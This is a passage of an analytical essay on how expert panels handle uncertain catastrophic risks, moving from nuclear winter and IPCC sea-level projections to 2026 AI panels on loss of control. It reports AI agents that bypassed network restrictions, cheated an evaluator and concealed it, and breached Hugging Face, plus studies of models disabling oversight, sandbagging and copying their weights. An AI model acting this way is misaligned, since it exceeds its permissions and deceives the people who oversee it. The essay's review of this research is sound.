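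According to the summary, sunlight for marine life might fall by up to half in the worst cases, ice might spread and persist, and food production would suffer. But the National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not connect any of the four wars to an outcome. The report therefore has no estimate of, for example, how cold the northern summer would be after a war with 400 explosions. The committee mainly recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

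There are respectable reasons for this. Most published simulations covered wars unlike the four in the report, and running new ones would have been a major research project. The committee also argued that uncertainty always grows from the first explosion to the last effect on society. That is a reasonable warning about predicting panic or trade, but too strong as a general rule. The 1985 committee had explained that once smoke blocks nearly all sunlight, uncertainty about its exact amount matters less for how dark it gets.

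At the launch, the panel urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible if most earlier studies assumed unrealistically large wars. But governments also need to know how bad a plausible war could be, and they can't learn that from a report that gives no outcomes. The 1985 committee recognized the danger that readers would mistake a lack of numbers for reassurance. It gave a range even though it had weaker computers and much less research to draw on.

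Scarce observations don't easily explain the difference between the two reports, because nobody had observed a nuclear winter in either period. The later committee had more models but also more reasons to distrust them. Its question was also much broader, covering everything from burning plastic to financial panic, which makes it harder to give a single answer.

### Eighteen to 59 centimetres

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports, and governments approve the main summary line by line. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions and how the climate responded. That range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica.

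An ice sheet loses ice mainly when its surface melts, which models could simulate fairly well in 2007, or when its glaciers slide faster into the sea. Floating shelves of ice at the coast hold many of these glaciers back. When the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica broke up in 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up within months. Much of West Antarctica is even more vulnerable because its ice rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes down inland. If the edge of the ice retreats into deeper water, thicker ice meets the sea and the flow can increase further.

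The models of the time could not reproduce these sudden accelerations, so the IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing at the increased rate measured between 1993 and 2003. It said it lacked published research to support anything more. It did give one example, in which the extra flow grew in proportion to global warming and the upper figures rose by another 10 to 20 centimetres. It also warned that it could not rule out larger values, and gave no upper limit for sea-level rise.

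All of this was in the summary, but the range was reported much more widely than the warning. The previous report, in 2001, had given a maximum of 88 centimetres by 2100, and some newspapers announced that the IPCC had reduced its forecast. The IPCC explained that the ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had used the same treatment of uncertainty. Readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres, the top of the new range, for the worst case, although the range excluded the process most likely to cause a larger rise.

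People who had to build things needed estimates that went beyond the IPCC's. In 2008, a Dutch government commission on flood protection used an upper estimate of 1.3 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 for the coast of the Netherlands. The US academies were also willing to go beyond the IPCC. California and other public bodies had asked for estimates they could use in planning, and in a 2012 report on the US west coast, a National Research Council committee projected a global rise of 50 to 140 centimetres by 2100.

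The IPCC's later reports brought the missing ice back in stages:

| IPCC report | Projected rise across emissions scenarios | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm by 2100 | Considers a major loss of West Antarctic ice this century very unlikely |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm by the 2090s | Excludes future rapid changes from the range |
| 2013 | 28–98 cm by 2100 | Includes an estimate, and says a collapse in parts of Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
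| 2021 | 28–101 cm by 2100 | Describes a rise of nearly 2 metres separately, with low confidence |

The ranges are not exactly comparable, because their starting dates differ slightly and they cover different shares of the possible outcomes. Still, the 2021 report solved a problem that the 2007 report had not, by keeping its main range for processes that scientists understood fairly well and giving a separate estimate for ice-sheet collapse, labelled as low confidence. Ice-sheet models had improved in the meantime, but the new format did not depend on anyone having observed a collapse, so the IPCC could have published a second, labelled estimate in 2007.

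### The limits of consensus

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had worked on IPCC reports, and three colleagues used the sea-level estimate as a main example in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in 2007. They accepted that consensus had been valuable when governments needed convincing that people were changing the climate. But they argued that governments, once convinced, needed to know more about what might go badly wrong, and that a process designed to find agreement was poor at providing that information.

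Oppenheimer and colleagues were particularly worried about gaps that all models share. If ten models omit the same process, their results may agree closely and still be wrong, and a panel that measures uncertainty by the spread of results will be too confident. They wanted the IPCC to give more weight to other evidence, such as observations, ancient climates and the judgement of individual experts, and to describe disagreements among its authors in its reports.

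The article is a short argument based on a few examples, so it cannot show how often consensus has this effect. The IPCC also had a fair defence, since it had stated the omission openly and a made-up figure for ice flow would have drawn justified criticism.

For a 2012 article on the West Antarctic ice sheet, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC participants and examined the panel's documents. They found that new observations had made the report's authors less certain than their predecessors in 2001. They also blamed how the IPCC had chosen the authors and organised them into writing groups, which made it harder to agree on a projection. On this account, new evidence of danger helped to remove the danger from the headline figure, because it undermined confidence in the old models before better ones existed. Something similar could happen with AI if surprising incidents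 convinced a committee that existing tests were unreliable, and it responded by making no estimate.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer generalised the argument in their 2013 paper *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, proposing that climate scientists tend to make less alarming predictions than the evidence justifies. They attributed this to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint, scepticism and lack of emotion, so dramatic conclusions feel less scientific to them than dull ones and have to meet a higher standard of proof.

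Part of their evidence came from comparing old predictions with later observations. Sea level, for instance, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the IPCC's central projections from 2001 implied less than 2. They also cited research showing that American newspaper reports of new findings were far more likely to describe climate change as worse than expected than as milder. They then discussed the history of predictions about Arctic ozone and West Antarctica.

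None of this proves a general bias. Thirteen years is a short time for sea level, which varies naturally from decade to decade. Newspapers prefer bad news, so the findings they report are a poor sample. The four authors also picked cases they already knew well, and three of the authors had previously criticised the IPCC's treatment of the same ice sheet. A low prediction may also come from missing physics rather than caution. To show that caution was responsible, a researcher would need drafts, minutes or interviews showing that experts held a more alarming view than they published.

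A broader comparison gives the idea some support. For a 2018 article, Andra Garner and colleagues collected more than 70 studies of future sea level and found that upper estimates from individual studies were generally higher than the IPCC's. One possible reason is that consensus makes a panel conservative. Another, as they acknowledged, is that studies define their upper estimates differently. For the same projections, an upper estimate with a 1% chance of being exceeded is higher than one with a 5% chance.

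### Panels that overstated a danger

Expert panels have also overstated dangers, as Brysse and colleagues recognised. In 1990, the IPCC expected the world to warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow. The actual rate over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than it had assumed. A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change made a worse error, saying that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report that relied on a magazine article, and the IPCC had to withdraw it in 2010. A consensus process therefore does not reliably filter out dramatic claims, even when they are badly sourced.

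In 1979, a US academy committee estimated that if industry kept releasing chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, they would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. By 1984, after chemists had revised their measurements, another academy committee had lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%. The next year, British scientists reported that ozone over part of Antarctica was falling by about a third every spring. The models behind the academy estimates had missed this loss because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

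Correcting every academy report upwards would therefore be wrong. Adding a fixed allowance for an academy's own timidity would have made the 1979 estimate less accurate. In most of these cases, a number from an incomplete model looked more complete than it was.

### What a committee on AI would lack

A consensus report can warn of catastrophe even when observations are scarce. The 1985 committee had two bombed cities and some forest fires as evidence, and it still warned of a possible disaster on a continental scale. The IPCC had more direct observations of ice than the committee had of nuclear smoke, but it left rapid ice loss out of its range for sea-level rise. The important difference was that the committee could calculate each step of its projection, at least roughly, while the IPCC no longer trusted its only method for calculating one step of its own.

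Both panels could draw on physics even where data were missing. Laboratories can measure how much light a gram of smoke absorbs, and the amount of fuel in a city limits how much can burn. Glaciologists could also set limits without a good model of the ice. In 2008, Tad Pfeffer, Joel Harper and Shad O'Neel calculated how fast glaciers would have to move to produce various amounts of sea-level rise, and concluded that more than 2 metres by 2100 was physically implausible. The IPCC had declined to give such an upper bound a year earlier.

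AI researchers have no agreed model of this kind. They can measure how often a system breaks into a test network or how long it works without help, but they have no accepted equation for converting those results into a probability that people will lose control of it. A committee could divide the path to disaster into stages, as the biology committee did for AI-assisted attacks, but it would have to estimate many of them from expert opinions, which differ by far more than a factor of two or three. It also could not easily rule out an answer as impossible, because no known law excludes a very low or a very high probability. The systems and the people using them would also respond to each other, whereas smoke does not adapt to avoid being removed by rain.

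This is a good reason for an academy not to publish a single probability of extinction. It's a weaker reason to avoid the subject, because the nuclear committee assumed a war and studied what would follow without estimating how likely the war was. An AI committee could likewise assume that several thousand copies of a capable agent were running on computers outside their developer's control, then ask how quickly people could find them, what damage the agents could do in the meantime, and which services would have to shut down to stop them. Security specialists could test parts of this on isolated networks. The committee could state plainly that it was not predicting whether an agent would ever try to escape, just as the nuclear committee stated that it was not predicting a war.

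## Expert panels that did assess loss of control

On 21 September 2026, five days after the Fellows wrote to Paul Nurse, a panel of 40 experts working for the UN, not for an academy, published a study of how people could lose control of AI agents. AI agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so the panel had a real example of an escape, whereas the nuclear committee had to imagine a war. Two other international groups wrote about loss of control in 2026. None of the three groups estimated how likely it is, but all treated it as a proper subject for scientists.

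### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, but do not recommend policies. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members must write a report every year and can add shorter briefs on any subject within their remit.

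In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first report that AI's abilities were improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also said that nobody had reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests in order to avoid being shut down. These warnings take up little space in the report, which also covers jobs, health care, minority languages, deepfakes and the safety of children.

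### The incident and the September brief

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The UN panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that the agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

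Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI announced this publicly a day later. It has since admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

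The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents tried to succeed at their tasks in ways OpenAI had not intended, they were skilled enough to get past the restrictions, and weaknesses in the test environment let them reach other computers.

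The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which a company can fix. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better network security would not remove that problem, and a more capable agent might understand the new safeguards and plan around them.

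The panel treats the breach as an established event, then examines how the same mechanisms could lead more capable agents to cause more serious harm. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It also refuses to conclude that people could stop stronger agents because OpenAI stopped these ones.

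The panel also writes in the brief that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes this passage to criticise it. A committee that included both Christiano and Klainerman could probably have agreed to the panel's wording. The press release is more dramatic, announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a breach that the panel blames partly on poor security.

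The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so it reviews practices that other dangerous industries use. Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rely on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, among other practices. Reporting is especially important for AI because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel also considers making companies pay for the damage they cause, but notes that courts might struggle to establish what caused the damage and that some losses could be too large for any one firm to cover.

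### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio chaired the second, more than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but had no veto.

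The February report has a section of about eight pages on loss of control. It defines the term more narrowly than the UN panel does, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". OpenAI's agents did not meet that definition, because the company stopped them. Under the UN panel's definition, OpenAI arguably did lose control of them for a while. The report and the panel use nearly the same three conditions for loss of control. The report said that current systems could not cause it, while the panel said in September that the conditions had come together. These findings are compatible because they concern events of very different severity.

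The February report sets out the evidence for each ability a system would need. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models increasingly identified when they were being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one laboratory study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to a new server.

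Other evidence was more reassuring. Agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a system would probably have to do to keep copies of itself running. A system would also have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, but researchers had seen only simple versions of these abilities, mostly in laboratories.

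Some of the February report soon went out of date. It drew on research published before December 2025 and gave a doubling time of about seven months for the length of task agents could complete. By July the UN panel was citing four to seven months, and the breach at Hugging Face came less than six months after the report was published.

Bengio and colleagues describe experts' disagreement about loss of control more carefully than its probability. Some experts think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find even human extinction plausible. The paper cites published work on both sides and traces the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This is useful because researchers can investigate all three. But the paper does not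 give the number of experts who hold each view, so a minister could not tell from its section on loss of control whether the sceptics are a small minority or about half the field.

The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the decision, recounts that Bengio told Time that American officials "provided feedback on earlier versions" and then declined to sign the final one. Time could not establish whether the officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international cooperation. Most of the world's governments, including Russia's, are also missing from the list of those that nominated advisers, though that does not mean they refused. The governments that took part supported the project without approving the text, and the report states that it does not necessarily represent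 any government's views.

### The Singapore Consensus

A third group avoided the argument about probability by discussing only what researchers should do next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed a meeting that Singapore organised in May. The contributors included academics, staff of government safety institutes, and employees of five competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

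The Singapore group agreed that AI systems that resist oversight had become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. It wanted tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways for people to check the safety work that AI companies now hand over to AI. The participants gave up little by agreeing, since a company can endorse research on loss of control without accepting that its own products might cause it. But the group did explain what the research was meant to prevent, which the US academies' committee on AI and work did not do when it recommended alignment research.

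### How the panels compare with academies

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | US academies' consensus study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The General Assembly sets the field, and members choose subjects for briefs | Governments asked for a report on advanced AI, and the writers decide its content | The sponsor and the academies agree a statement of task |
| Who takes part? | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | A chair and more than 30 writers, with advisers whom governments nominate | Usually 10 to 20 experts whom the academy's president appoints |
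| Who must agree? | Members reach a "broad consensus" and need not endorse every point | The chair has ultimate responsibility | Members, usually unanimously, though they may dissent |
| How long does it take? | About three months for the first report, and two months from OpenAI's admission to the brief | About a year between editions | Typically six months to two years |
| Who reviews the draft? | No UN body approves the findings | Outside specialists, advisers, companies and civil society groups | Outside experts whose names the committee does not know, with independent monitors |
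| Who pays? | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, supply the secretariat | The sponsor, or the academies themselves |

The biggest difference is that loss of control was clearly within the UN panel's remit, whereas a US committee on jobs or medical robots would have needed permission to study it. But the Royal Society's committees are as free as the UN panel to choose their subjects, so freedom alone does not lead experts to study loss of control. Someone with influence also has to want to study it, and the UN panel had Bengio as a co-chair.

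The groups' different decision rules can be used to test whether the need for consensus makes scientists cautious. If it does, a report for which the chair is ultimately responsible should be more alarming than one on which 40 people broadly agree. But the chair's report in February stressed what AI systems could not yet do, while the UN panel was already warning of catastrophic outcomes in early July, before anyone had disclosed the breach. The test is imperfect because Bengio helped to lead both groups and AI improved between the two reports. A "broad consensus" is also easier to reach than unanimity, since a member who dislikes one sentence can let it pass without seeming to endorse it.

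Academies could work as quickly as the panels did; the US cybersecurity consultation took about ten weeks. The UN panel gave up some checking for speed. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it during their annual meeting in New York, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. The February report had many more reviewers, but its writers decided which comments to accept. Independent monitors like those at the US academies would be valuable because experts disagree so much on this subject.

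### Are the panels biased towards alarm?

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, July 2026) criticized the UN panel for not publishing its members' financial and other interests. The panel had named its donors but had not disclosed how much they gave or on what conditions. The critics, all researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, did not claim that anyone had captured the panel. They pointed out that the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests, and that even the IPCC, which keeps its experts' disclosure forms confidential, has a standing committee to review them.

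They also noticed that the panel's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. This criticism has some merit. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang worked on both the Safety Report and the Consensus, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on both the UN panel and the Safety Report. The three documents are therefore not independent judgements that loss of control deserves attention. An academy would probably have tried to balance Bengio by appointing people who disagreed with him.

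Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its framing, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. So was Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AI will transform the world as fast as its developers expect, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the report's writers. Many members of the UN panel work on subjects such as children's rights, African languages or medicine, and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of loss of control. They may not have argued with Bengio about it, however, and the panel has published no record of its discussions.

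The July critics also thought the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate was to document them. The September brief partly addresses this criticism by reporting that experts are divided about extinction. The critics had also asked whether governments could filter the panel's work as they do the IPCC's summaries. The press release states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

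Dependence on companies is harder to fix. The UN panel warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it also relied on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do. For the brief, it used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Hugging Face's account is a useful check because the company was the victim and had no reason to protect OpenAI. But only OpenAI had full records of what its agents did, and an academy committee would have had the same problem.

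In October, Tucker and colleagues made a more fundamental objection, that the agents had done what OpenAI built them to do. They argued that a system will take harmful shortcuts if a company gives it a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces the rules weakly. They saw the breach as corporate misbehaviour, and argued that by calling it misalignment the panel made a negligent company look like the victim of a mysterious machine. Salvaggio had already objected in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it.

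The critics are right that OpenAI was responsible, but this is compatible with the panel's explanation, because one of the panel's three conditions is an unsafe environment, which the company controls. OpenAI at first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, but says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it has since understood that its models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This is an admission that OpenAI had trained the models badly, though a sceptic might reply that it also makes them sound impressive.

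The October critics would rather rely on liability than on a contested theory of catastrophe. Liability would have been enough to justify action over Hugging Face, and it gives companies a reason to be careful. But it protects much less well against the harm the February report was about, which nobody can reverse or afford to compensate.

They also object to describing agents as if they had human motives. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it then writes that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. That wording goes too far, but it does not undermine the main finding, since an agent that hides its activity is difficult to supervise whether or not it has a mind.

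### Do academies now leave the subject to others?

Academy members were prominent in this work. Bengio is a Fellow of the Royal Society, as is Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the February report. Two other senior advisers, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, belong to the US National Academy of Sciences. The February report also lists the Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences as reviewers. So months before the 42 Fellows wrote to Nurse, somebody at the Royal Society had probably read a draft that discussed extinction.

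Several people worked both for the US academies and on the February report. Dietterich was on the academies' committee on machine-learning safety, which set loss of control aside, and then advised the February report, which gave it a whole section. David Autor, from the academies' committee on AI and work, reviewed the report informally. Advisers and reviewers have much less influence than authors, so neither man necessarily agreed with the report. But their involvement makes it less likely that the academies left the subject out because their experts had never come across it.

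An academy might reasonably decide that another report on loss of control is unnecessary. The groups already divide up the work to some extent. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to the risks of the most advanced AI partly because the UN panel would cover broader ones. According to United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also warned, in a brief on AI deception, that deception can lead to loss of control. However, neither the Royal Society nor the US academies have publicly said that they left the subject to these bodies. The US academies updated their overview of AI safety work three days after the UN panel published its brief, and could have referred readers to it. This division of work also cannot explain their earlier silence, since the US academies' report on AI and work came out two months before the first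 *International AI Safety Report*.

When California needed figures for planning, the US academies assessed sea-level rise themselves instead of leaving it to the IPCC, and Washington now has a similar need on AI risk. The US government declined to back the February report, and when the UN panel presented its report in Geneva in July, the United States took part only "at the working level", according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. American officials who distrust an international panel might still listen to an academy that Congress chartered. A US committee could also recommend government policy, which the UN panel and the February report may not do.
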